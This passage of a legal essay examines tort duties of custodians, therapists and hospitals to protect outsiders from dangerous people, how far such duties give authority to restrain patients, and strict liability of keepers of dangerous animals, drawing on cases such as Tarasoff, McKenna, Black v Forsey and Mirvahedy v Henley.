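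Therapists who treat outpatients have even less control. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a voluntary outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him to a mental hospital. They detained Poddar briefly, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months after the threat.

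*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976) held that her parents, who alleged these facts, could sue the therapists for failing to warn her. The therapist-patient relationship was special enough to create a duty to someone the therapist had never met. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar, even though they were the only defendants who had detained him.

Washington's Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). Jan DeMeerleer murdered Rebecca Schiering and her nine-year-old son, tried to murder her older son, and then killed himself. He had been an outpatient of the psychiatrist Howard Ashby for nine years and had talked about suicide and homicide, but had never named the family as possible victims. The court held that Ashby had a special relationship with DeMeerleer and had to take the care that his profession's standards required.

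A separate opinion in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* objected that section 315 concerns a duty to control someone, so it applies only where control is possible. The Supreme Court of Washington, which decided *Volk*, had stressed this point the same year in *Binschus v. Department of Corrections*, describing a jail's duty to outsiders as one of reasonable care to control its inmates. The objection is a good one, because an outpatient's psychiatrist may be able to adjust the treatment or start commitment proceedings but cannot supervise the patient at home. Any duty the psychiatrist has depends more on what the psychiatrist knows, or should know, than on power over the patient. Section 41 fits *Volk* better than section 319 does because it refers to reasonable care instead of control.

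Washington's courts still require more than a brief encounter. In *Konicke v. Evergreen Emergency*, an appeals court rejected a claim because the defendants' relationship with the dangerous man had not been "definite, established, and continuing".

### What the custodian has to know

A custodian must control a dangerous person only if the custodian knew or should have known of the danger. In *Ajirogi v. State*, Kobayashi quotes a comment to section 319 that describes two situations. The person may belong to a class of people who commonly cause injury, or may have an individual tendency to do so that the custodian knows or should know about. The law treats custodians as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have found out, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Brock's parole officer did not know that he was drinking regularly, but she would probably have found out if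 she had called his girlfriend.

*Ajirogi* concerned a man who escaped from a Hawaii state hospital. The hospital had known him for years, and the trial judge found that it had carelessly let him escape, but the majority ruled for the state. Kobayashi, dissenting, accused the majority of playing down what the hospital knew about the man and of deciding a question of foreseeability that belonged to the trial judge.

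Constructive knowledge is harder to apply to therapists. Professional bodies including the American Psychiatric Association told the court in *Tarasoff* that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that their predictions are wrong more often than right. Justice Tobriner replied that the law expected only the skill and care usual in the profession, and that a wrong prediction would not prove negligence. In any case, the therapists in *Tarasoff* had allegedly predicted the killing correctly.

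Justice Mosk agreed with the result only for that last reason. He would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence, because asking what they should have predicted would lead the court into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". His rule would be easier to apply, but it would give a therapist who suspected that a patient was dangerous a reason not to ask.

Families can rely more on other people's judgment. Garrard said a court should consider how far a relative could reasonably rely on medical or psychiatric advice. If doctors send a patient home and say he is safe, his mother is not obliged to realize that they are wrong.

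A custodian may know that someone is violent without expecting him to kill. In *Nova University, Inc. v. Wagner* (Supreme Court of Florida, 1986), two boys lived at a university's residential centre for children with serious behaviour problems. They had hurt younger children there and often ran away. In February 1975 they ran away again and beat four-year-old Peter Wagner, who died, and his six-year-old sister Christy, who suffered serious permanent injuries. The court held, by four votes to three, that the centre had a duty under section 319 to guard against foreseeable attacks on outsiders. Chief Justice McDonald, dissenting, might have accepted a duty if the centre had known that a child tended to commit a particular act and the child had then injured someone that way.

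### What reasonable care involves

The court in *Nova* left open whether the centre had been careless, and stressed that a centre that takes reasonable care is not liable, whatever the children do. The centre required residents to get permission before leaving but had no security measures to enforce the rule. The mother would still have to show that reasonable care required further measures, and that they would have prevented the attack.

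Lord Morris took the same approach in *Dorset Yacht*. The officers did not have to guarantee that nobody would escape, and an escape would not by itself prove negligence. Borstals deliberately gave trainees some freedom to teach them to behave without a guard standing over them. Lord Morris would not have required the officers to impose stricter control than their instructions allowed. Lord Reid and others in the majority were prepared to leave decisions about how much freedom to allow largely to the authorities, but going to bed in breach of orders was not such a decision.

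The required precautions depend on what the custodian can do. A prison can lock its doors and count its inmates. A parole officer can test for alcohol, check where a parolee is living and ask for an arrest warrant. A therapist has to assess the danger with ordinary professional skill and may then have to warn the intended victim, tell the police or take some other step. In *Tarasoff*, the therapists had told the police, but arguably they also had to warn Tatiana once Poddar was free again.

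Sometimes a sensible precaution, such as locking up a gun, doesn't require confining anyone. In *May v. Goulding* (Black 1961), the Supreme Court of Michigan considered a mentally ill 15-year-old who was at home on leave from a state hospital. His parents had left a rifle and several hundred rounds of ammunition where he could get at them. He held up a grocery store and then shot a deputy sheriff in the head, seriously injuring him. The court thought a jury could find both parents negligent, but it ordered a new trial because the judge had put improper questions to the first jury.

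A warning is useful only if the people at risk can be identified. Tatiana was easy to identify, but the duties in *Taggart* and *Volk* extend to anyone the offender or patient foreseeably endangers. A therapist whose patient speaks vaguely of killing people cannot warn everyone who might be in danger, but can change the treatment, monitor the patient more closely, or try to have the patient confined. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (May 2017), written with Washington's hospital and medical associations, told clinicians that the duty now clearly covered outpatients and voluntary inpatients. It was less certain which health professionals owed it.

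### The danger of confining too many people

Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, feared that therapists would send harmless people to hospital to avoid lawsuits, because they could not tell which threats were serious. He cited a 1975 estimate that as many as twenty harmless people were confined for every one who would commit a violent act.

That figure is good evidence that psychiatrists were bad at predicting violence. It does not show that a duty to protect others leads them to confine more people, because they were already committing too many without the threat of liability, as Clark himself said. To test his prediction, one would have to compare commitments before and after courts imposed the duty, or between states with different rules.

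Tobriner answered that the therapists could have warned Tatiana without taking away Poddar's liberty, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. A California statute also made therapists in public employment immune from claims that they should have had a patient confined, so the parents could sue only over the failure to warn. Clark thought warnings would also do harm, because patients who feared that a therapist might repeat what they said would stay away or hide their violent thoughts. He expected more violence as a result.

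Tobriner's answer is less convincing when the patient has not identified anyone. According to Mondaq's *Washington Supreme Court Issues Decision in Case Involving Liability of Mental Health Professionals*, the court in *Volk* considered the importance of avoiding unnecessary confinement and the difficulty of controlling patients. It imposed the duty anyway and left a jury to decide whether the attack was foreseeable. *Volk* gives psychiatrists more reason to seek confinement than *Tarasoff* does, because there may be no one to warn.

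Fear of being sued could stop people from taking anyone in. The dissenters in *Nova* thought liability would raise the cost of caring for troubled children and reduce the number of places for them. In *May*, Justice Souris adopted a former colleague's opinion that no sensible person would take a mental patient home on leave if it meant risking everything they owned. The colleague argued that if the public benefits from letting patients go home, the legislature should spread the cost of the occasional mistake among taxpayers.

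The Home Office made a similar argument in *Dorset Yacht*, borrowing from a New York court that feared prison officials would give up minimum-security work schemes. Lord Reid said that British public servants were made of "sterner stuff", but that does not answer the argument. His evidence about an earlier case is more useful. In 1951 a county court held the prison authorities liable when two trainees escaped from an open Borstal and damaged a truck. The institution held about 290 trainees and had recorded 172 escapes in the previous year. The case was well publicised, yet no wave of claims followed.

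Callow pointed out that Washington pays the legal costs and any damages when someone sues a parole officer who acted in good faith and within the scope of the job, so the officer has less reason to be overcautious. The state does not cover these costs for a family that takes in a dangerous relative.

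## Does a duty to protect others give a custodian the right to restrain?

Courts have mostly looked at what authority a custodian already has to restrain someone, then decided how much duty to protect others that authority can support. They could have chosen to let the duty create the authority. If a hospital is liable to a neighbor for what its patient does to her, it seems reasonable that the law should let the hospital hold him. In Hohfeld's scheme, though, the hospital's duty to the neighbor does not by itself give it a privilege to hold the patient. Nor does fear of a lawsuit make it lawful to lock somebody up, though it may give a custodian a motive to do so.

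### Fitting the duty to the authority

In *Poncher v. Brackett* (1966), Doris Poncher sued a boy's grandparents because he had assaulted her. She alleged that they had voluntarily taken custody of him after officials warned them that he might be dangerous, and had then let him live alone in separate quarters, drive a car and walk around the neighbourhood by himself. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the California Court of Appeal allowed part of it to continue. It was not enough for Poncher to say that the grandparents stood in the place of the boy's parents, because that was only a legal label. She had to allege, as she did elsewhere in her complaint, that they actually had custody and control of him. The court reasoned that a parent's liability rests on the ability to control the child "rather than the relationship as such", and thought this even clearer for a grandparent.

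The court relied on a New York case, *Carmona v. Padilla*, in which a nine-year-old had injured another child with an arrow. His grandmother had supervised him for years, and he was shooting in a narrow space that was part of her house. Justice Botein said that her position in the household gave her "much greater authority to restrain her grandchild" than a stranger would have, and that responsibility came with it. Her duty was perhaps less extensive than a parent's, which he thought was probably related to parents' powers to restrain their children.

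*Carmona* is better evidence than *Poncher* here because being able to control someone is different from having the authority to do it. A strong neighbour could pin a nine-year-old to the ground without having any right to. Judges in family cases seldom need to separate ability from authority, since the adults who run a child's life normally have both. But a hospital can still lock a patient in after its legal power over that patient has ended.

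Some of the judges who imposed duties on custodians of adults also started from the custodian's authority. Lord Morris relied on the Borstal officers' right to control their trainees, and Callow relied on the conditions that parole officers could enforce. Neither judge had to decide what happens when the law requires a custodian to release someone.

### *McKenna* and the less restrictive option

In July 2004 Stephen Rose was in New South Wales with his friend Phillip Pettigrove, who had a long history of chronic paranoid schizophrenia. Rose was worried about him and arranged for the Manning Base Hospital in Taree to admit him, according to the High Court of Australia's summary of the case. The hospital detained Pettigrove under the state's mental health statute. A psychiatrist, Dr Warwick Coombes, read Pettigrove's medical records from Echuca, his home town in Victoria, and spoke to Pettigrove,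 his mother and Rose. They all agreed that Pettigrove would stay overnight and that Rose would then drive him to his mother's home, where he could continue his treatment.

The hospital discharged him the next day, and he killed Rose on the journey. He told the police that he had acted on impulse, believing that Rose had killed him in a past life. He later took his own life.

Rose's mother and two sisters sued the health authority for the psychiatric injuries they suffered after his death. At trial they argued that the hospital was careless to put Pettigrove in Rose's care for a long drive, not that it was careless to discharge him. The trial judge found no carelessness. He was not satisfied that a reasonable person in Coombes's position would have seen a significant risk of what happened, and he found that Coombes had followed widely accepted professional practice.

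The state's Court of Appeal reversed that decision by two votes to one. As the University of Melbourne's *No Duty to Detain Individuals with Severe Mental Health Problems* explains, the majority emphasised that Rose was not a stranger to the hospital, because its staff had met him and taken his views into account. The dissenting judge, Garling, thought that a duty to detain Pettigrove to protect Rose would conflict with the statute and place an "intolerable" burden on the hospital.

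In *Hunter and New England Local Health District v McKenna* (2014), the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for the hospital. It held that neither the hospital nor Coombes owed the relatives a duty of care, so it did not consider whether anyone had been careless. The Mental Health Act 1990 required hospitals to restrict a mentally ill person's liberty no more than necessary. Under section 20, a hospital could not detain even a mentally ill person, or continue to detain them, unless its medical superintendent believed that "no other care of a less restrictive kind" was appropriate and reasonably available.

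A duty of care to outsiders would instead have required the hospital to ask whether Pettigrove posed a foreseeable and significant risk to other people, and then to respond as a reasonable person would. The judges thought that a reasonable person would often keep a patient in for as long as he was ill, which was not what the statute required. They applied the principle from their earlier decision in *Sullivan v Moody* (2001) that if a proposed duty would create inconsistent obligations, that is ordinarily a reason to deny that it exists. They also doubted that the duty could be confined to Rose, because it was hard to see why the hospital would owe it to him but not to everybody else Pettigrove might meet.

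The court went further than the conflict required. Section 20 allowed detention when the superintendent thought nothing less restrictive was appropriate, and the Act's definition of a mentally ill person already referred to protecting others from serious harm. A duty to form that opinion carefully, and then to take only lawful precautions, would not have required the hospital to hold anyone illegally. The relatives' complaint did not depend on detention either, because the hospital could have warned Rose more fully or planned the journey differently without keeping Pettigrove another night. The judges greatly doubted that the choice of companion could be separated from the decision to discharge, but they did not explain why.

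The decision in *McKenna* is easier to defend as a judgment about incentives. Parliament wanted doctors to give patients the benefit of less restrictive options. Doctors may find fewer of those options appropriate if they know that an injured outsider can sue and cannot be sure what a court will later call reasonable. Justice Clark had the same worry in his *Tarasoff* dissent, and *McKenna* contains no more evidence for it than his dissent did.

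### Where the authority comes from

A custodian needs legal authority to restrain an adult. In a 1996 case, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *In re L* (1997), Sir Thomas Bingham traced this principle to Magna Carta.

Parents have authority over their children simply because they are parents. The torts scholar William Prosser, whom the court quoted in *Poncher*, described it as a special power of control that parents must use reasonably to protect others. The guardian of a mentally disordered adult has much less authority. Under England's Mental Health Act 1959, a guardian had the powers of a parent over a child. The 1983 Act reduced them to such matters as deciding where the patient lives and requiring him to attend for treatment. This removed a means of lawfully restraining people who needed restraint for their own safety, as the Court of Appeal noted, but they still needed as much looking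 after as before.

For most detained patients, the authority comes from statute. In *R (Sessay) v South London & Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust (2011)*, England's High Court set out the main provisions of the Mental Health Act 1983 as they then stood. A hospital could detain someone for assessment for up to 28 days, on two doctors' recommendations, if this was needed for the patient's own sake or to protect other people. In an emergency, it could detain someone for up to 72 hours on one doctor's recommendation. A suitably qualified nurse could hold an in-patient for up to six hours.

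The Act treated permission and obligation separately. A completed application gave the hospital's managers authority to detain the patient. A different section provided that an approved mental health professional "shall" make the application if satisfied that one ought to be made and that it was necessary or proper to make it personally. Parliament evidently did not assume that either provision made the other unnecessary.

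*Sessay* also shows that people who act responsibly still act unlawfully if they lack the right power. In August 2010 two police officers went to Sawida Sessay's home after a neighbour complained that she was not caring properly for her child. They decided that she was mentally disordered and took her to hospital, reasonably believing that this was best for her. To remove her from her home under the 1983 Act, they needed a warrant, and a doctor or mental health professional with them. They had neither, so they relied on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which protects people who act in the best interests of someone unable to decide for themselves. The police later agreed that the removal had been unlawful. Concern for the child would not have helped their argument, because the part of the 2005 Act they relied on allows restraint only to prevent harm to the person restrained.

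Common law also has a defence of necessity, which can excuse what would otherwise be a tort, such as pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. In the House of Lords' *In re L* (1998), Lord Goff said this defence covered detaining people who were a danger to themselves or others, so far as this was necessary, and cited three cases from 1772, 1862 and 1863. He admitted he had not known of them until the lawyers showed them to him.

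The House of Lords had already severely limited this power in *Black v Forsey*, a Scottish case that reached it in 1988. A hospital had detained a patient under a short-term statutory power. When that period ended, the hospital tried to detain him for another, although the statute prohibited successive periods. It argued that the common law allowed it to do so.

*Opinion of Lord MacLean* (1992), a later Scottish judgment, recounts the history of the prohibition. Doctors could once detain a patient for seven days in an emergency and then issue another recommendation when the week ended. This practice had become fairly common when Parliament stopped it in 1983. Lord Keith found it inconceivable that Parliament had banned repeated detentions under a scheme full of safeguards while leaving hospitals free to repeat them without any. If hospital authorities had ever had a common-law power to detain,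 the statute had removed it by implication.

Lord Keith accepted that a private individual could still detain a mentally disordered person in a case of necessity. Weightmans' *Powers of restraint* quotes Lord Griffiths, who thought this power covered only temporary restraint of someone who had run amok and was manifestly dangerous, "a state of affairs as obvious to a layman as to a doctor".

*Forsey* is very hard to reconcile with the idea that authority comes from responsibility. If the patient had run amok in the street, a passer-by with no duty to protect anyone could have seized him. The hospital authority was responsible for his care but could not keep him on the ward. Its staff could presumably have restrained him as a passer-by could, but only while the emergency lasted. The power depended on the immediate danger, and the hospital's responsibilities did not enlarge it.

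Parliament filled the gap in July 1991 with an Act that allowed further detention if a patient's condition changed late in the 28-day period, he needed to stay for his own sake or to protect others, and there was no time to apply to a court before the period ended. The need to protect people was evidently a good reason to create this power, but hospitals did not have it until Parliament acted.

Even then, the limits on detention were precise. The patient in MacLean's case was at the Royal Edinburgh Hospital, and she stayed voluntarily after her 28-day detention ended at 2 pm on 10 June 1990. At 1.45 pm the next day, with her bags packed, she told her doctor that he could not detain her, but he did. MacLean held that the new detention was lawful because the statute prohibited it only "immediately after" the old one, and nearly 24 hours had passed. He also said that a hospital must let a patient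 go as soon as its legal authority to hold her ends. If she had tried to leave at 2 pm on 10 June, her doctor would have been in the same difficulty as the doctors in *Forsey*.

The House of Lords allowed necessity to justify more where a patient does not object. Mr L, a 48-year-old autistic man who could not speak, began hitting his head at a day centre in July 1997. An ambulance took him to hospital, where a psychiatrist admitted him without using the 1983 Act, though she would have detained him under it if he had resisted. The couple he lived with wanted him home, but the hospital would not release him. The Court of Appeal, applying *Forsey*, held that the detention was unlawful and awarded him £1.

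Lord Goff disagreed. He thought the hospital had not imprisoned Mr L on its unlocked ward, and that necessity justified the ambulance journey and his treatment. He distinguished *Forsey* because it concerned compulsory detention. Although he said the doctors owed Mr L a duty of care, he did not treat that duty as their justification. Lord Nolan thought the hospital had detained Mr L but that necessity excused it. Lord Steyn listed the safeguards that a patient admitted in this way lacked, including a second medical opinion for certain treatments and access to a tribunal. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that the detention had breached Mr L's right to liberty, largely because the common law gave him too little protection against arbitrary confinement.

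### What the custodian owes the person confined

A custodian with authority to confine someone still has obligations to that person. In January 1957 a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson to a state hospital at the urging of his father, who thought Donaldson had delusions. Donaldson stayed there for nearly 15 years, although there was no evidence that he had ever been dangerous and he had supported himself for about 14 years before his commitment. In 1963 a halfway house offered to take him. The superintendent, Dr O'Connor, replied that he would release Donaldson only to his parents, who were too old and frail to look after him. A college friend asked four times to take him, without success. Donaldson was released after O'Connor retired, and he immediately found a job in hotel administration.

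A jury awarded Donaldson $38,500 against O'Connor and a colleague. O'Connor's main defence was that he believed in good faith that state law allowed him to keep sick people indefinitely, even if they were harmless and received no treatment. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot confine a harmless person, without some further reason, if he can live safely outside alone or with willing help. It sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether O'Connor's reliance on state law protected him from paying damages. In a passage reprinted in Open Oregon's *Legal Limits on Civil Commitment*, the Court said that public dislike was no better a reason to confine mentally ill people than to confine ugly or eccentric people.

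Donaldson's original commitment was not in dispute. A custodian may therefore start with lawful authority to confine a patient and lose it because the patient is harmless and able to manage outside. A hospital that confines all its patients to avoid lawsuits from outsiders can expect some lawsuits from the patients themselves.

Nicholas Romeo, by contrast, clearly needed care. At 33, he had the mental capacity of an 18-month-old. After his father died, his mother could not control his violence, and a Pennsylvania court committed him to Pennhurst, a state institution. She later alleged that he was injured there at least 63 times. Some injuries came from his own violence and some from other residents' reactions to him. When he went to the infirmary with a broken arm, staff restrained his arms for parts of each day to protect him and the other patients, some of whom were in traction. His mother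 sued on his behalf over the injuries and the restraints.

In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Romeo's lawful commitment did not end his constitutional interests in safety and freedom from bodily restraint. The institution had to keep residents and staff reasonably safe, but it could restrain residents only "when and to the extent professional judgment deems this necessary" for safety or training. It also had to give Romeo reasonable training to reduce the need for restraint, so it could not rely only on tying his arms when he became violent.

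The lower court would have allowed physical restraint only for a "compelling necessity". The Supreme Court thought this too demanding for crowded, understaffed institutions. It held that judges should presume a qualified professional's decision is valid, and hold the professional liable only for a substantial departure from accepted practice. This test is more lenient than ordinary negligence. A hospital unsure whether to restrain a patient may therefore face a greater risk of liability to someone he injures than to the patient on a constitutional claim.

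Both cases involved constitutional claims against state officials. A patient suing a private custodian would normally have to bring a tort claim such as false imprisonment, which requires no proof of carelessness. The custodian would then have to justify the confinement.

### Can the law require what it forbids?

There is still a serious argument that a duty to restrain must include permission to restrain. Suppose a court holds that the hospital owes the woman across the road a duty to keep its patient in. If the hospital also owes the patient a duty to let him out, it will wrong one of them whatever it does. A legal system that orders people to do something and then holds them liable for doing it gives them no usable guidance and treats them unfairly. On this view, a court that imposes a duty to confine implicitly decides that confinement is lawful.

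*Youngberg* gives this argument some support. The US Supreme Court described the institution's duty to keep people safe and then allowed as much restraint as professionals thought necessary for that purpose, so the permission to restrain extends roughly as far as the duty. *McKenna* supports the argument's premise, because the High Court of Australia agreed that the law should ordinarily avoid giving people inconsistent obligations.

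But the premise is only that a hospital should not have a duty to confine a patient whom it must also release. A court can prevent that conflict by enlarging the permission to confine or by shrinking the duty. The judges in *McKenna* also wanted to avoid inconsistency, and they concluded that there was no duty. *Youngberg* did not create authority out of a duty either, because a court had already committed Romeo and he did not challenge the commitment. The safety of others helped to determine what staff could do to someone they were already entitled to hold.

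A court can keep the duty but limit reasonable care to lawful measures. In *Tarasoff*, the therapists' immunity for failing to confine Poddar did not prevent a claim for failing to warn. The hospital whose order expires at midnight might likewise have to warn the woman, tell the police, or apply for a new order that afternoon. If it carelessly forgets to apply, a court could hold it liable for that failure and still find that it had no right to keep the patient after midnight.

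The premise is also open to doubt. Someone who contracts to sell the same house to two buyers is bound by both contracts, even though he cannot perform both. He has to compensate the buyer who does not get the house, and few people would call this unfair, since he created the conflict himself. Something similar may be true of people who create dangers. Suppose a host secretly drugs a guest, who becomes violent for several days. The host probably has no right to lock him in the cellar until the drug wears off, but should still pay compensation if the guest attacks a neighbour. The neighbour can base a claim on the drugging, without having to show that the host had a duty to imprison the guest.

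Whether the law should expand a custodian's right to restrain or narrow the duty to protect others depends largely on how strong a claim the restrained person has to be left alone. That claim is weak when a grandmother takes away her nine-year-old grandson's bow, and strong when a hospital would hold an adult on a locked ward for weeks. Where a legislature has already set the terms on which hospitals may detain such a patient, judges have good reason not to add further grounds just to make the power match the duty.

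A narrower duty leaves people like Rose's family to bear their own losses. The High Court made the health authority pay their costs of the appeal, but they received no damages. If the public wants patients to have the least restrictive care available, there is a good case for using public funds to compensate the people those patients injure, much as Justice Souris's former colleague suggested in *May*. Compensation would then not depend on a finding that the hospital should have kept the patient in.

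## Is strict liability for dangerous animals a duty to restrain them?

Courts already award damages to some injured people without deciding whether anyone should have restrained what hurt them. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls a neighbour, the zoo has to pay her even if its cages were stronger than a reasonable person would have built. Courts don't have to weigh the tiger's liberty against her safety, as they do with a psychiatric patient, because the tiger has no legal claim to freedom. It is less clear what the zoo did wrong. It may have been wrong to keep a tiger at all, or it may have owed her a guarantee that the tiger would not hurt her. It may also have done nothing wrong and still owe her money.

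### Tigers, dogs and a camel

Section 22 of the Restatement (Third), reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. The section defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is "likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury".

Under section 23, owners of other animals, such as dogs, are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the particular animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. The harm must also come from that tendency. The owner of a placid dog that bites for the first time is therefore not strictly liable under section 23, although Simons reports in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that about half of American jurisdictions have changed this by statute.

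The words "unless restrained" describe the animal and do not instruct its keeper, so a tiger counts as dangerous even while it is asleep in a secure cage. The standard jury instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024) makes keepers liable "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". The claimant has to prove that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal, that she suffered harm, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing it, but she does not have to prove anything about how it was caged.

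The English courts settled this question in *May v Burdett* (1846), in which a woman sued over a bite from a pet monkey without alleging that its owner had been careless in looking after it. The court held that she did not need to allege carelessness, because the owner was liable for keeping the monkey after he knew that it bit.

For wild species, the law stopped requiring proof that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. It presumed that he knew, and he could not rebut the presumption (Mulheron 2016, *Liability for animals*). In *Filburn v. People's Palace* (1890), a jury found that the exhibitors of an elephant had not known it to be dangerous, but they still had to pay the man it attacked. Lord Justice Bowen said that a person who brings something dangerous onto his land "must take care that it is kept under proper control". He also said that someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous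 class "takes the risk of any damage it may do". The first remark sounds like a duty and the second more like an acceptance of risk, but Bowen did not need to choose between them.

The rule can be very hard on careful keepers. In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), a Queen's Bench Division case, somebody broke the rules by bringing a dog into a funfair booth. The dog upset a passing circus elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured a woman who worked there. Mr Justice Devlin thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because the law classes elephants as wild animals. He also held that the other person's misconduct with the dog was no defence.

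The distinction between wild and domestic animals can also be hard on victims. In *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), a camel bit and badly injured the hand of a zoo visitor who was feeding it apples. Lord Justice Scott said that the keeper of a wild animal has an "absolute duty", but the Court of Appeal held that camels are domestic animals everywhere in the world. The visitor therefore had to prove that the zoo had been careless or knew this camel was likely to bite, and he could prove neither. He would have had a much better claim if a zebra had bitten him, because English courts classed zebras as wild.

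### Frightened horses on the A380

Parliament replaced these rules for England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely, "unless restrained", to cause severe damage or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Because only domestication in the British Islands counts, a zoo can no longer rely on the fact that camels carry loads in other countries.

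For all other species, section 2(2) sets three conditions for liability. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe. That likelihood must come from characteristics that are not normal for the species, or that are normal only "at particular times or in particular circumstances". The keeper must also know about those characteristics. Lady Justice Hale noted that her colleagues had called the subsection "remarkably opaque", "somewhat tortuous" and "inept".

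She did so in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor* (2001). One night in August 1996, something that nobody ever identified frightened three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through an electric fence and a barbed-wire fence and fled for about a mile to the A380, a busy dual carriageway. One of them ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car, seriously injuring him. The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate, so the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had not been negligent.

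The remaining dispute was about section 2(2). Any horse will bolt if something frightens it badly enough, so the Henleys' horses had behaved normally. Their lawyer argued that Parliament could not have meant to impose strict liability for normal behaviour. Hale disagreed, because bolting is normal for horses only in particular circumstances, and the Act covers such characteristics. To be liable, the Henleys did not need to know that anything had frightened the horses that night. They knew that horses bolt, which gave them a reason to be vigilant and a chance to insure.

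In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords upheld this result by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls thought that people who keep an animal they know can be dangerous might fairly bear the risk, but that accidents with ordinary animals could also be seen as part of the "give and take of life". He thought Parliament had already chosen between these views.

*Mirvahedy* still causes problems for claimants as well as keepers. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes an unsuccessful claim by a rider who fell from a horse on a training gallop. The judge could find only that the horse had shied to one side because it saw or heard something, or thought it had.

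It is hard to identify anything the Henleys should have done differently, short of not keeping horses. The Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, did not claim that keepers like them should act differently. It thought that the keeper of a dangerous animal could reasonably bear the special risk of keeping it and could insure against that risk more easily than a potential victim. These reasons for making the keeper pay would apply equally if everyone agreed that he had behaved perfectly.

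Other countries limit strict liability for animals differently. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of an animal liable for the injuries it causes. If the animal is domestic and serves the keeper's work or livelihood, he can avoid liability by proving that he supervised it with proper care or that the harm would have happened anyway. A careful German dairy farmer may therefore escape liability for harm done by a cow, while an equally careful owner of a pet dog would not. Article 1243 of the French Civil Code does not distinguish between wild and domestic animals. The owner, or whoever is using the animal, is responsible for the damage it does, whether it was in that person's custody or had strayed or escaped.

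### The sleeping bear

Strict liability covers only some of the harm that a dangerous animal can cause. The Restatement (Second), which Simons quotes, gives the example of a man who leads a tame bear along a public road. If the bear mauls somebody, he is strictly liable. But suppose the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful motorist runs into it on a dark night. The motorist must prove that the owner was negligent, because the accident had nothing to do with what makes bears dangerous and a sleeping cow would have done just as much damage to the car.

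English law has a similar limit for ordinary species. In an earlier case, which the Court of Appeal discussed in *Mirvahedy*, an intruder let horses out of a field and a driver hit two of them. The driver lost because the horses' presence on the road caused the accident, whether or not they were galloping or in a panic. Mirvahedy won because panic had driven the Henleys' horses out of their field and into the traffic. The motorist who hit the sleeping bear might have a stronger claim in England, where section 2(1) covers "any damage" by a dangerous species.

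The Restatement (Third) also limits who can claim strict liability. A neighbour mauled by an escaped tiger has a strict-liability claim against the zoo, but a visitor who came to look at the tiger does not. Section 24 excludes people who come near an animal to get some benefit from it, and the drafters also applied this to vets and dog groomers. People excluded by this rule can still sue for negligence. If the victim was careless, section 25 reduces the damages.

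Under the English Act, the keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. He is usually not liable to trespassers either, but if he kept the animal as a guard, doing so must not have been unreasonable. In *Cummings v. Granger*, an untrained Alsatian attacked a woman in a scrapyard. She lost because she was trespassing and had accepted the risk.

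Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) notes that, under the American Restatement (Second), a person has a defence to strict liability if the law required him to keep or transport the animal. A railway that has to accept a crated leopard as freight can use this defence, but a man who buys one for his garden cannot. The leopard is equally dangerous in both cases, and the railway may be just as able to insure. The exception makes sense if strict liability depends on choosing to keep the animal.

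Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a keeper who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper, and so remains liable for it, until another person becomes its keeper. Someone who releases a pet puma on a moor is therefore liable for the damage it does there. But a person who takes in a stray to stop it causing damage, or to return it, does not become its keeper just by having it. The Act treats these helpers more leniently than *Estate of Mathes* treated the mother who gave her dangerous son a home, and it gives people no reason to leave a loose animal alone for fear of being sued.

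The Act also lets people deal with animals they do not own. An occupier may detain somebody else's cattle if he finds them on his land under nobody's control. Within 48 hours he must tell the police, and the owner if he knows who it is, and he must give the cattle adequate food and water. After 14 days he may be able to sell them. A farmer may kill a dog that is attacking his sheep if there is no other reasonable way to stop it, but he must report the killing to the police within 48 hours to rely on this defence.

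Neither man has to do any of this, but both need permission because the animals belong to someone else, and the conditions on that permission largely protect the owner. In Hohfeld's terms, these permissions are privileges against the owner, and Parliament created them separately from the owner's liability.

### Water, filth and stenches

Courts have applied similar reasoning to things other than animals. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, mill owners had a reservoir built on land above disused mine workings. When the contractors filled it, the water broke through the old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The contractors had been careless, but the mill owners had left the work to them and did not know anything was wrong.

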